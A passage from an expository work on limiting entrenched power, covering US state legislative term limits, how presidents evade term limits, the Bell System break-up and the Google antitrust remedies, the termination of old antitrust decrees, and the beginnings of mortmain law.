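*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) treats a term limit as a default rule that a leader can overcome with enough political support. Overcoming a term limit usually takes more support than renewing an agency under a sunset clause. A legislature can renew the agency with an ordinary bill, but a president who wants to stay past a constitutional limit generally has to get the constitution changed.

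### Sixteen states with limits

Voters in California, Colorado and Oklahoma approved the first modern limits on state legislators in 1990. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, by Carey, Niemi and colleagues, counts 21 states that adopted them in the early 1990s. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors limits, reports average voter support of 68 percent. Supporters wanted to stop people from making a career of the legislature. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that states could not limit the terms of members of Congress, so the movement's lasting results are in the states.

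Six states later lost their limits. According to Ballotpedia's *Term limits in the United States*, the highest courts of Massachusetts (1997), Washington (1998), Oregon (2002) and Wyoming (2004) struck them down, mostly on technical grounds. The legislatures of Idaho (2002) and Utah (2003) repealed theirs. Legislators in those two states could remove the limits on their own time in office because the limits were ordinary statutes, not constitutional provisions.

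Ballotpedia's *Impact of term limits on state legislative elections in 2024* lists 16 states that now limit state legislators' terms, including North Dakota, where voters adopted limits in November 2022. The limits cover 2,069 of the country's 7,386 state legislative seats, or 28 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*. In ten of these states the limit applies to consecutive terms, so a legislator who reaches it can run for the other chamber, or sit out for a while and then run again. The other six set lifetime limits.

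### What the limits changed in state capitols

*Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell, 2004) compares turnover in every state legislative chamber, with and without term limits, from the mid-1980s to 2002. A long decline in turnover continued through the 1980s but stopped in the 1990s, which the paper attributes to term limits. The effect depended on the length of the limit and on what other offices departing legislators could seek. Members also moved between chambers more often in states with limits, so many who left one chamber stayed in politics.

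Supporters also expected limits to bring different kinds of people into office. Carey, Niemi and colleagues tested this in 2002 by surveying legislators in all 50 states and found that limits had "virtually no effect" on the types of people elected. The Cato Institute says limits helped women, Hispanic Americans and other nontraditional candidates run. Both could be true, since more such candidates may run without winning more seats. More of them may also have been running in every state, and a survey that includes states without limits can better separate that trend from the effect of limits.

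In *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, a book based on a survey of legislators, Carey, Niemi and Powell found that term limits reduced the time members spent securing money for projects in their districts. Members also gave more weight to the needs of the whole state and to their own conscience. Supporters had hoped for roughly these changes, but the evidence comes from legislators' descriptions of themselves.

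The same book found signs that power was moving from majority party leaders to governors and possibly to legislative staff. A joint project of the National Conference of State Legislatures, two other organizations that serve state officials and a group of political scientists reached a similar conclusion. Its guide, summarized in vLex's *A look at term limits*, reports that limits produced inexperienced lawmakers, polarized legislatures and strengthened the executive branch, without bringing the promised diversity or reducing careerism. The sponsors work for legislatures and have reason to dislike limits, just as the Cato Institute has reason to defend them, but the academic surveys also report the shift of power to governors.

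Suppose a state house has two-year terms and a three-term limit, and every member serves all three terms. If members' starting dates are spread evenly, a third of the seats change hands at each election. The average member begins a session with two years of experience, and nobody, including the speaker and the head of the budget committee, begins with more than four. With a six-term limit, a sixth of the seats change hands and the average rises to five years.

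A legislature's budget committee has to question a budget that the governor's staff spend much of the year preparing. Most states also limit governors' terms, but not those of officials in the governor's budget office or the agencies. A budget director with 20 years in the job may face a committee head who arrived four years ago and must leave in two. Knowledge, and some of the power that comes with it, then accumulates among unelected officials without term limits.

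Term limits can weaken sunset review. Colorado limits legislators to eight consecutive years in each chamber, and an executive department conducts its sunset reviews. If a licensing board comes up for review every ten years, few of the legislators who voted on the last review will still be in the same chamber to judge whether the board did what they asked.

The effect on lobbyists' influence is less clear. An experienced lobbyist can supply the knowledge that a new legislator lacks, and if Olson is right, small, well-organized groups will be the first to offer it. But a lobbyist who has spent ten years befriending a committee head loses that connection when term limits force the head out. The Cato Institute cites evidence from Maine, Michigan and Ohio that lobbyists disliked having to build new relationships. They may still have done this extra work better than anyone else, so their dislike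 of it doesn't show that they lost influence.

### Why Michigan changed its limits

Michigan had one of the strictest limits, with three two-year terms in the House and two four-year terms in the Senate. According to Ballotpedia's *Impact of term limits on state legislative elections in 2022*, the House limit barred 35 percent of members from running again that year, close to the third expected under a three-term limit.

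That November, voters replaced the rule with a limit of 12 years in total, which a legislator can serve in one chamber or divide between the two. Supporters argued that six years was too short to learn the work of the House, and that members spent much of that time looking for their next office. A member can now spend all 12 years in the House and gain experience before leading a committee.

Michigan's change to its term limits lowered the maximum time in the legislature from 14 years to 12, and supporters presented it as a tighter limit. Opponents noted that it doubled the time a member could spend in the House. The Senate has 38 seats and the House has 110, so most representatives could never have moved up and served the full 14 years, and for them the new limit is looser. The legislature also combined the change with a popular financial disclosure requirement for state officials in one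 ballot proposal, so nobody could vote for disclosure alone. Supporters of Section 702 did much the same when they attached its renewal to the defense bill.

### The two-term custom and the Twenty-second Amendment

Limits on heads of government are much older. In ancient Athens, nobody could serve more than two years on the governing council in a lifetime. Delegates to the 1787 US Constitutional Convention planned until almost the end to give the president a single seven-year term, but finally allowed unlimited re-election.

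Jefferson thought the Constitution's lack of presidential term limits was a serious defect. Voters could in theory remove a president every four years, but he told Madison that this was "a power which will not be exercised". Two years later he made the same argument about the power to repeal laws.

George Washington left office after two terms, and later presidents followed his example until Franklin Roosevelt won a third election in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. The Twenty-second Amendment, which the states ratified in 1951, turned the custom into law by barring anyone from being elected president more than twice. Three-quarters of the states would have to agree to change it.

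Ginsburg and colleagues found term limits for leaders in 47 percent of constitutions outside Latin America in 1950 and in 73 percent by about 2010. In Latin America, where nearly every country already had a limit, the share fell from 95 percent just after the Second World War to 85 percent. The limits have also become looser, allowing leaders to stay in office about twice as long as they once could.

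### Do limits deprive voters of good leaders?

Alexander Hamilton opposed presidential term limits because they would force out experienced leaders, perhaps in an emergency when the country most needed them. David Hume had made a similar objection to compulsory rotation. The Twenty-second Amendment, for example, would have forced Franklin Roosevelt out in January 1941, the year the United States entered the Second World War, although voters had just reelected him. The limit works against voters' wishes, since an unpopular president would lose anyway.

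Hamilton worried about former presidents wandering among the people "like discontented ghosts". Gouverneur Morris, another delegate to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, feared that a president with no hope of re-election would enrich himself quickly or try to keep power by force.

Ginsburg and colleagues argue that a majority adopts a term limit in advance, knowing that the country will lose some good leaders, because it expects to gain more from regular replacement. The majority does not fully trust its own later judgment because a sitting president gets more press coverage, controls public resources and can scare off strong challengers. His re-election is therefore weaker evidence that he is the best person available. Regular departures also push parties to prepare successors, and rivals who expect a turn have less reason to attempt a coup. Some leaders regarded as irreplaceable, such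 as George Washington and Nelson Mandela, left office voluntarily, while Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan had his country's limit lifted for himself.

The argument over term limits depends partly on unsettled facts. Ginsburg and colleagues found little research on whether leaders in their last term serve the public or themselves, or on whether an incumbent's advantage keeps growing. If the advantage shrank after a few years, voters could remove a bad leader without a term limit, and the limit would do less good.

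One proposed compromise is to raise the share of the vote a candidate needs for each term. A candidate might need only the most votes to win a first term, more than half to win a second and 55 percent to win a third. Voters could then keep an exceptional leader, but only with enough support to offset the advantages of incumbency. Liberia instead halved the length of a president's terms after the first two, in 1943.

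### How often presidents evade their limits

Ginsburg and colleagues compared the term limits in written constitutions with the dates on which leaders took and left office since 1875. Of 352 leaders who reached their limit, 89 tried to stay and 71 succeeded. Among the 160 who had come to power in a democracy, 15 overstayed (about 9 percent), compared with 56 of the other 192 (29 percent).

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied 234 presidential terms that were due to end in 106 countries from 2000 onward, and wrote a memo on what happened in each country. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded. Excluding the strongest democracies, about half tried.

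In both studies, roughly a fifth of the leaders who reached a term limit stayed past it. The older study has fewer attempts to stay but a higher success rate, probably because an attempt that failed in 1890 left less evidence than one that failed in 2010.

The presidents whom Versteeg and colleagues studied all used legal methods rather than simply ignoring the constitution, as some earlier leaders had done. The table groups the cases by main method.

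| Method | How it works | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Removes the limit, adds a term or lengthens terms | 40 | 25 |
| Courts | Judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Placeholder | An ally takes the office and the former president keeps control | 6 | 2 |
| New constitution | The count of terms starts again from zero | 5 | 5 |
| Delayed election | The president stays until a vote takes place | 3 | 3 |

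All 16 attempts to abolish presidential term limits by amendment succeeded, but only four of 15 attempts to add a term did. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to the presidents' power, since only a very powerful president tries to abolish the limit. In 2015, Rwanda's legislature wrote an amendment that limits future presidents to two five-year terms but allows Paul Kagame to remain until 2034, when he would have been president for about 35 years.

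Public resistance was the usual reason amendments failed. In Burkina Faso in 2014, Blaise Compaoré seemed to have the votes in parliament to extend his 27-year rule. Some of his allies formed a new party, tens of thousands of people protested, a crowd burned the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign. In Malawi in 2002, a bill to abolish the limit fell three votes short of the required two-thirds after eight members of the president's own party campaigned against it. Churches, students and foreign donors opposed a second attempt, as did businessmen who hoped to win more government contracts under a new president.

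People who expect to gain from the next leader have a reason to defend term limits. The most important are often politicians in the president's party who are waiting for their turn. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party defeated an attempt to lift the limit.

The way Versteeg and colleagues counted cases may exaggerate the importance of protest. When a president never made a formal proposal, they counted an attempt only if he had taken concrete steps and the idea had caused unrest. Their count of failed attempts would therefore omit a president who quietly dropped a plan after a private warning from judges or party leaders. They say that such borderline cases were few, and the large protests in Burkina Faso and Paraguay would count under any definition.

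### A court that stopped a president, and a party that freed one

Courts usually side with presidents who try to stay in office past a term limit. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts helped in 30 percent of the successful attempts, and only one court, in Colombia, had ever halted an attempt.

The Colombian constitution originally allowed a president one term. Congress approved a second term for Álvaro Uribe in 2004, the Constitutional Court accepted the amendment, and he won again in 2006. His supporters then proposed a referendum on a third term, and Congress agreed to hold it, but the court blocked it on 26 February 2010. Seven of the nine judges found defects in the procedure, which supporters might have been able to correct. Five also held that a third term would change the constitution so much that it amounted to replacing it, which only a constitutional assembly could do. Uribe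 stepped down, although by some reports 90 percent of Colombians approved of him.

Niger's constitutional court made a similar ruling in 2009, and President Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges and appointed new ones. Soldiers removed him in February 2010, about a week before the Colombian ruling. The two courts made much the same legal argument, but the outcomes differed because Uribe obeyed the ruling.

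El Salvador barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, but in 2021 Supreme Court justices selected by President Nayib Bukele's party ruled that he could run again, and he won easily in 2024. Associated Press' *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025) reports that on 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to let presidents run indefinitely. According to International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025), the legislature ratified the changes without debate and cut Bukele's current term from five years to three, moving the next election to 2027.

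Dominican Today's *El Salvador's Assembly greenlights indefinite presidential re-election and six-year terms* (2025) reports that Ana Figueroa, who sponsored the amendments, argued they would empower Salvadorans. This is Hamilton's case for letting voters decide. But the amendments also lengthened presidential terms from five years to six. They abolished the second round of voting as well, so a president can now win with less than half the vote. Voters can re-elect a president indefinitely, but they will have fewer chances to remove one, and the opposition can no longer unite behind one candidate in a run-off.

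Some constitutions try to protect their term limits from change. Under a clause in Honduras's constitution, a president who even proposed changing the limit immediately lost his office. In June 2009 the army took President José Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he proposed a referendum that his opponents saw as a first step toward re-election. The clause helped cause a constitutional crisis, and it didn't preserve the limit, which the Honduran Supreme Court later found unconstitutional. Ginsburg and colleagues think it may work better to let any change apply only to future presidents, as Bolivia's 1880 constitution did. A sitting president would then gain nothing from an amendment, although he could still try to remove that rule first.

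### Changes in 2026

Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe was due to leave office in 2028 under a limit of two five-year terms. On 7 July 2026 he signed an amendment that lengthened terms to seven years and moved the next election to 2030. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026), a statement by Human Rights Watch, adds that parliament, rather than voters, will now choose the president. Lengthening terms was a rare method in the earlier data, with four attempts, two of them successful.

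In June 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 135 to 50 to limit prime ministers to eight years in total. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister for 16 years when he lost the April election to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won two-thirds of the seats. Debrecen Sun's *Parliament votes* (2026) explains that the limit counts all time in office since 2 May 1990, so Orbán can't return as prime minister. His party objected that the limit could interfere with the will of the people.

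A retroactive term limit that excludes a particular rival is open to abuse, because a new government could write one to target whichever opponent it feared most. Hungary's rule also binds Magyar, who would automatically lose office after eight years. But his party changed the constitution with its own votes, and a later government with two-thirds of the seats could change it back. *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending his term as head of state* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reports that a July amendment by the same majority set limits for members of parliament and removed President Tamás Sulyok about three years before his term was due to end.

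In the United States, Donald Trump had spoken of a third term, and his company sold "Trump 2028" merchandise. Rediff's *I'd love to run for 3rd term but* (2026) reports that he said in August 2026 that he would love to run but that the Constitution did not allow it.

Some lawyers think a president could serve a third term despite the Twenty-second Amendment, because it forbids only a third election. A writer in The Bulwark argues that Trump could run for vice president and take over if the president resigned. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible" to be president from becoming vice president, so the dispute is whether a person who cannot be elected president is also ineligible to be president. The UnPopulist's *Nice Try, President Trump, But There Is No Third-Term Presidential Loophole* replies that the best reading of the Constitution rules out a third term, and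 that such arguments exploit gaps in a document whose writers could not foresee every trick.

### Leaving the office and keeping the power

A president can also obey the limit and keep ruling through someone else. This failed in four of the six cases that Versteeg and colleagues found, perhaps because a successor who holds all the powers of the office has little reason to keep taking orders. In the best-known success, Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, became prime minister under his ally Dmitry Medvedev, and returned as president in 2012. Rafael Trujillo, dictator of the Dominican Republic, did much the same. He gave up the presidency to his vice president in 1938, citing the American two-term custom, and took the office back after Roosevelt broke that custom.

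Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party stayed in power as the presidency changed hands, much as Putin and Trujillo did as individuals. All eleven presidents who held office between 1938 and 2000 belonged to the party, and each served one term. The rule against re-election helped the party last, because ambitious politicians who stayed loyal could expect their own chance at high office. The rule kept any one man from holding on to power but did little to check the party, which chose each president.

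Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that countries at risk of authoritarian rule should require leaders to leave office only temporarily. They reason that a president who can hope to return is more likely to go, and that other politicians can gain strength while he is away. They therefore doubt that the American lifetime ban is the best model. Russia's experience supports only the first half of this argument. Putin left office on time, but he kept control of the government for the four years in which a rival might have established himself.

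## Breaking up a dominant firm: the Bell System and Google

A company can stay dominant no matter how often its leaders change, as Mexico's ruling party did. Parliament could open the East India Company's trade to rivals each time its charter came up for renewal, but most modern companies have charters that don't expire. In the United States, the main legal check on their market power is antitrust law, which sets no schedule for reviewing them.

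Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolize a trade, although a firm may keep a monopoly that it won with a better product. To break up a firm, the Justice Department or another plaintiff must decide to sue, prove that the firm shut out rivals unlawfully, persuade the judge to split it and defend the order on appeal. If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of success, a break-up would happen about 24 percent of the time.

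These cases also take years. The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, count only one Section 2 break-up of a monopolist in the previous hundred years, the 1984 split of the Bell System.

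### AT&T's settlements of 1913 and 1956

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System, which ran most US telephone service. In the early 1910s it was buying up independent telephone companies and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. Facing antitrust action, it promised in 1913 to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to connect the independents and to stop buying competitors without federal approval. It kept the telephone companies it already owned. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them, and AT&T resumed buying independents.

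The Justice Department sued again in 1949. Bell's local telephone companies had exclusive supply contracts with Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, and Bell refused to license its patents to competitors. The department wanted to break up the system but settled in 1956 for a consent decree that left it whole. Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

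The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. Bell Labs, the company's research arm and the inventor of the transistor, had done wartime work and basic science, so 58 percent of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on these patents. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it relies on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's and compared the count with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. Over the first five years, citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

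Almost all of the gain came outside telecommunications, and Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020. Bell's local companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made, so a rival manufacturer could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The decree therefore did little for the market that had prompted the suit. It did much more for the semiconductor industry, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the suit with helping independent chip makers get started.

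These results measure how inventors used existing patents. They can't show whether companies that expect to lose their patents this way would do less research.

### The 1974 suit and the 1984 split

By 1974 the Bell System employed a million people, and its revenue equaled 1.7 percent of US economic output. It provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service and a similar share of long-distance service, and it made 82 percent of telephone equipment. Its power came mainly from the local lines, because anyone who sold telephones or long-distance calls needed those lines to reach customers.

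In November 1974, after years of complaints from competitors, the Justice Department sued under Section 2. It alleged that Bell refused to connect rival long-distance companies and rival equipment to its local lines, and that its local companies steered most of their equipment purchases to Western Electric.

The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle, and said he would litigate the case "to the eyeballs". He believed that regulation gave Bell a reason to shut out rivals. Regulators held down local telephone rates, so Bell could profit from its local lines by using them to win business in less regulated markets.

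AT&T agreed to a new decree on 8 January 1982. It may have accepted partly to escape the 1956 decree, which kept it out of the computer business. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local companies, which became seven regional companies known as the Baby Bells. The new decree required them to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and barred them from making equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

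The local companies soon began to buy from suppliers other than Western Electric, whose share of the Bell System's equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

### Patents after the split

Many people feared that the split would ruin Bell Labs, whose researchers had won several Nobel Prizes. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this with patent records. The Patent Office sorts inventions into subclasses, such as the transmission of digital information, and divides each subclass into narrower groups. Watzinger and Schnitzer treated a group as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared these 232 groups with 6,144 others in the same 75 subclasses.

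Patenting in the two sets of groups followed similar trends from 1970 until the announcement of the break-up. Patenting then grew faster in the telecommunications groups, with an estimated 1,065 extra patents a year from 1982 to 1990, or 2.6 percent of all US patents granted to American inventors in an average year of that period.

| What Watzinger and Schnitzer measured | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
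|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications patents by US inventors | +19.0% | +7.0% to +31.1% |
| The same, without software and data patents | +16.1% | +2.4% to +29.8% |
| The same as the first row, without Bell and its successors | +20.8% | +7.7% to +34.0% |
| Patents by Bell and its successors | −107 a year (−24%) | −148 to −67 a year |
| Highly cited patents by Bell and its successors | +16 a year (+37%) | +13 to +19 a year |
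| Variety of technologies with new patents | +7.0% | +1.2% to +12.8% |

For the rows on Bell and its successors, Watzinger and Schnitzer used synthetic control, as Quandt and Jones did for states. They compared Bell's total patenting with a weighted average of patenting by IBM, Kodak and General Electric. The remaining rows use difference-in-differences.

Bell's successors patented less, but more of their patents proved important to later inventors. Total patenting rose because other companies more than made up for the drop. About 63 percent of the increase came from companies that already held patents, many of them in closely related technologies, so the split mostly opened the market to competitors that had been ready to enter it.

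Companies might have filed more patents without inventing more. In 1982 Congress created a specialized appeals court for patent cases, which may have made patents more attractive. To test this explanation, Watzinger and Schnitzer looked at the research budgets of 78 companies unconnected to Bell. In 1983, research spending at the telecommunications companies rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent, while spending in similar industries did not increase as much. This makes it less likely that companies only changed how often they filed.

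The 19 percent estimate could still be too high. If the split drew engineers out of neighboring fields, patents would have fallen in the comparison groups as they rose in telecommunications, and the method would count the same move twice. The estimate of Bell's own losses could also be too large, because IBM makes up 49 percent of the stand-in for Bell. The government dropped its suit against IBM on the day AT&T settled, and IBM may have patented more because it no longer faced a break-up.

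Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied Standard Oil, which the courts split into 34 companies in 1911. They found that patents in oil-related fields rose by 14.9 percent compared with similar fields. This result is weaker because patent records from before 1910 contain too little detail to identify oil-related fields, so they identified them from patents filed between 1931 and 1940. Fields with oil patents in the 1930s are more likely to have grown since 1911, so this choice could produce an increase even if the break-up had no effect.

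### Long-distance prices

Long-distance calls became cheaper after 1984, as customers gained a practical choice between AT&T and rivals such as MCI and Sprint. But at the same time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between states, changed how customers paid for the network. Long-distance rates had long helped cover the cost of local lines. After the split, long-distance companies paid the local companies an access charge for each minute of calls. The FCC then cut these charges and added a flat monthly fee to customers' bills.

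Suppose a call costs 40 cents a minute, including a 20-cent access charge. If the FCC halves the charge and the company passes on the saving, the price falls by a quarter without any new competition. The customer then pays back part of the saving through the monthly fee. The fall in long-distance prices therefore overstates what the break-up saved customers, and economists disagree about how much of the fall came from competition.

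### How the regional companies merged

A federal judge supervised the 1982 decree until Congress replaced it with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act let the regional companies offer long-distance service to their own customers once they had opened their local networks to competitors.

The regional companies began to merge in 1997, when Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis and Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX. SBC bought Ameritech in 1999. Bell Atlantic became Verizon in 2000, when it merged with GTE, another telephone company, and Qwest bought US West the same year. SBC bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, and the new AT&T bought BellSouth at the end of 2006. By then, 23 years after the breakup, the seven regional companies had become parts of three.

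The mergers reversed only part of the break-up. In 1996 the old AT&T had spun off Western Electric and most of Bell Labs as a separate company, Lucent, so the merged telephone companies still bought their equipment from others. Mobile and cable companies also gave customers other ways to make calls. But the 1996 act did not permanently bar the regional companies from merging, and regulators approved each merger with conditions.

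### Google's search monopoly

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google had paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. Few people change a default, so Google kept most of these users without having to compete for them.

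In September 2025 Mehta declined to order Google to sell its web browser, Chrome, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. He ordered Google to share search data with rivals and supply them with search results. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying to be the default, and later that year he limited default contracts to one year. The judgment lasts six years.

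The one-year limit works like a sunset clause, because Apple must decide again each year which search engine to offer first. But Google can outbid its rivals each time. State enforcers told the appeals court in October 2026 that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

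Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google argues that it earned its position by competing on the merits. Koenig's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (2026) reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the suit began.

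The remedies have been slow to start. Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, reports that at a hearing on 30 October 2026, Mehta expressed concern that they were still not ready nearly a year after his final order. Four days earlier, Google had told him that enforcers were demanding more than his order required. Unless Mehta extends the six-year judgment, such delays shorten the time in which rivals can benefit from it.

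### Google's advertising technology

A separate case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. A website owner uses a program called an ad server to choose which ad to show, and an ad exchange holds an instant auction for the space. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized both markets and illegally tied the two products.

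The Justice Department and a group of states asked her to order the sale of AdX. They also wanted Google to publish the code that picks the winning ad and, if necessary, to sell what remained of DFP later. She refused on 2 September 2026. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* describes the rules she adopted instead:

- Google may not require websites that use its ad server to use its exchange as well.
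- Rival ad servers must receive bids from AdX on the same terms as DFP.
- Websites may set different minimum prices for different exchanges and may take their data to a competing ad server.
- Google must explain how DFP selects ads and provide data on the prices considered for each ad.
- A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will check that it complies.

The government's expert estimated that lifting one of the banned pricing policies would by itself cut AdX's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, close to what rivals charge.

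Brinkema relied on the appeals ruling in the Microsoft case, which requires a "significant causal connection" between a firm's illegal conduct and its monopoly before a court can break the firm up. She found that lawful advantages, including advertisers' demand for Google's services, also explained Google's position. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her conclusion that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" and that distrust of Google could not justify one.

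She had also raised practical doubts during the trial. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that she questioned whether AdX had a credible buyer, since a purchase by a company such as Microsoft would trigger its own antitrust review. A court would almost certainly have suspended a sale during years of appeals, while rules on Google's conduct could take effect within a year.

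Critics doubt that the rules will be enough. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two Google decisions together change very little about its monopolies. In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over similar conduct. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem.

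Google has said it will appeal the monopoly ruling on its ad server, and the Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal of its own. The rules are due to take effect 60 days after Brinkema enters a final judgment and to last six years, compared with the 15 the government had asked for.

### The decrees that nobody ended

An end date on an antitrust decree works as a sunset clause. From the 1890s to the late 1970s, the Justice Department often settled antitrust cases with decrees that had no end date. In 1979 it decided that perpetual decrees were not in the public interest and began to limit new ones, usually to ten years, but it left the old ones in force.

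The Department of Justice (2018) reported that nearly 1,300 of these judgments remained when it began a review in April 2018. Some bound people who had died or companies that no longer existed, and others governed products nobody made anymore. The department's *Judgment Termination Initiative* lists an 1897 judgment against a railroad association among those the department proposed to end.

A company could always ask to end its decree, but the department would then investigate, which took time and money on both sides. A defunct company had no one left to make the request. The department had little reason to spend its lawyers' time on old decrees that no one was complaining about, so they stayed in force by default.

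In the 2018 review, the department changed the default by arguing that a judgment more than ten years old should end unless there was a compelling reason to keep it. It assigned a lawyer to each judgment, posted the ones it wanted to end, gave the public 30 days to comment, and then asked courts to end them, often in batches. Anyone who still relied on a decree had to notice the posting and object in time.

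The best-known decrees to be terminated were the Paramount decrees, which had regulated how film studios dealt with movie theaters since shortly after a 1948 Supreme Court ruling. A court ended them in August 2020 but kept two of the bans for another two years so that theaters could adjust, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Court Terminates Paramount Consent Decrees*. Those bans stopped studios from selling films only in bundles and from licensing a film to a whole theater chain in a single deal.

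Makan Delrahim, who ran the Antitrust Division during the review, reported its final figures when he resigned in January 2021. The division had reviewed over 1,200 decrees and ended over 850, about two-thirds of the original total (Delrahim 2021, *Delrahim Resignation Ltr*).

An end date on a conduct decree protects the company, which regains its freedom whether or not it still dominates the market. By contrast, the First Bank lost its privileges when its charter expired. A company that knows when its decree will end can also postpone aggressive plans until then. Ten years may be far too long for a decree on a dying industry and too short for one on a company that stays dominant for decades.

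### Do break-ups help?

The strongest evidence for break-ups is that milder remedies had failed in the Bell case. AT&T promised to connect rivals in 1913, opened its patents in 1956 and was closely regulated, yet competitors still struggled to sell telephones or long-distance service. Each remedy left Bell with the same reason to favor its own businesses. The split removed that reason for the local companies, which had nothing to gain from protecting Western Electric once AT&T no longer owned them. Patents then rose above the level reached under regulation.

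Skeptics such as the economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston think that better regulation would have been enough. The 1982 decree both split up the company and ordered equal access for every long-distance carrier, so the growth in patents reflects both changes. If equal access produced most of the benefits, the country could have had them without such a large corporate reorganization. But Bell had strong reasons to evade an access rule as long as it owned the local lines, and the court concluded in 1982 that conduct rules had not worked.

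Break-ups also have costs that patent counts don't measure. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported. By 1988 it imported $2.6 billion more than it exported, partly because the local companies were free to choose foreign suppliers. The wider choice benefited American customers but reduced domestic manufacturers' sales.

The Bell case may also be a poor guide to Google. Bell's local companies were already distinct businesses, with their own state regulators and a clear separation from the rest of the system, while AdX and DFP form a single product line. Google's search engine has no obvious equivalent of the local telephone line, since anyone can use a rival by typing its address. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether the Bell split is a model for today's cases. They think it depends on whether a firm controls something rivals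 can't do without, and whether other companies are ready to compete once they have access to it.

The advertising case comes closer to meeting those conditions, because websites depend on their ad server and rival exchanges already exist. Brinkema's order gives competitors equal access but lets Google keep both businesses, which is roughly what the skeptics say regulators should have tried with Bell. If AdX still charges about 20 percent after several years of equal access while rivals charge less, that would be evidence that ownership was the problem.

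## Endowments meant to last for ever

An endowment is a fund that an institution invests and spends only gradually, usually so that the money will never run out. A state agency needs legislators to fund it, and even a monopolist like Google needs customers, but an endowed institution already has the money it needs to continue. Many endowments belong to private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one family or company and give it away as grants. Meckstroth writes in *Private Foundations as Investors and Distributors of Tax-Exempt Charitable Dollars 1974-87* that foundations have no shareholders to answer to and that applicants compete for their money.

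In many foundations the trustees choose their own successors. A company's shareholders can vote to dissolve it, but a foundation usually closes only if its trustees decide to close it. In 1965 the US Treasury proposed that once a foundation was 25 years old, its donor and people connected to the donor should hold no more than a quarter of its board seats. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

### Mortmain and the wishes of dead founders

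Medieval English law tried to limit perpetual institutions by restricting the land they could acquire. A lord collected a payment when a tenant died and the heir took over the land, and got the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord lost this income for good when his tenant gave land to one. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 allowed the lord to seize such land.

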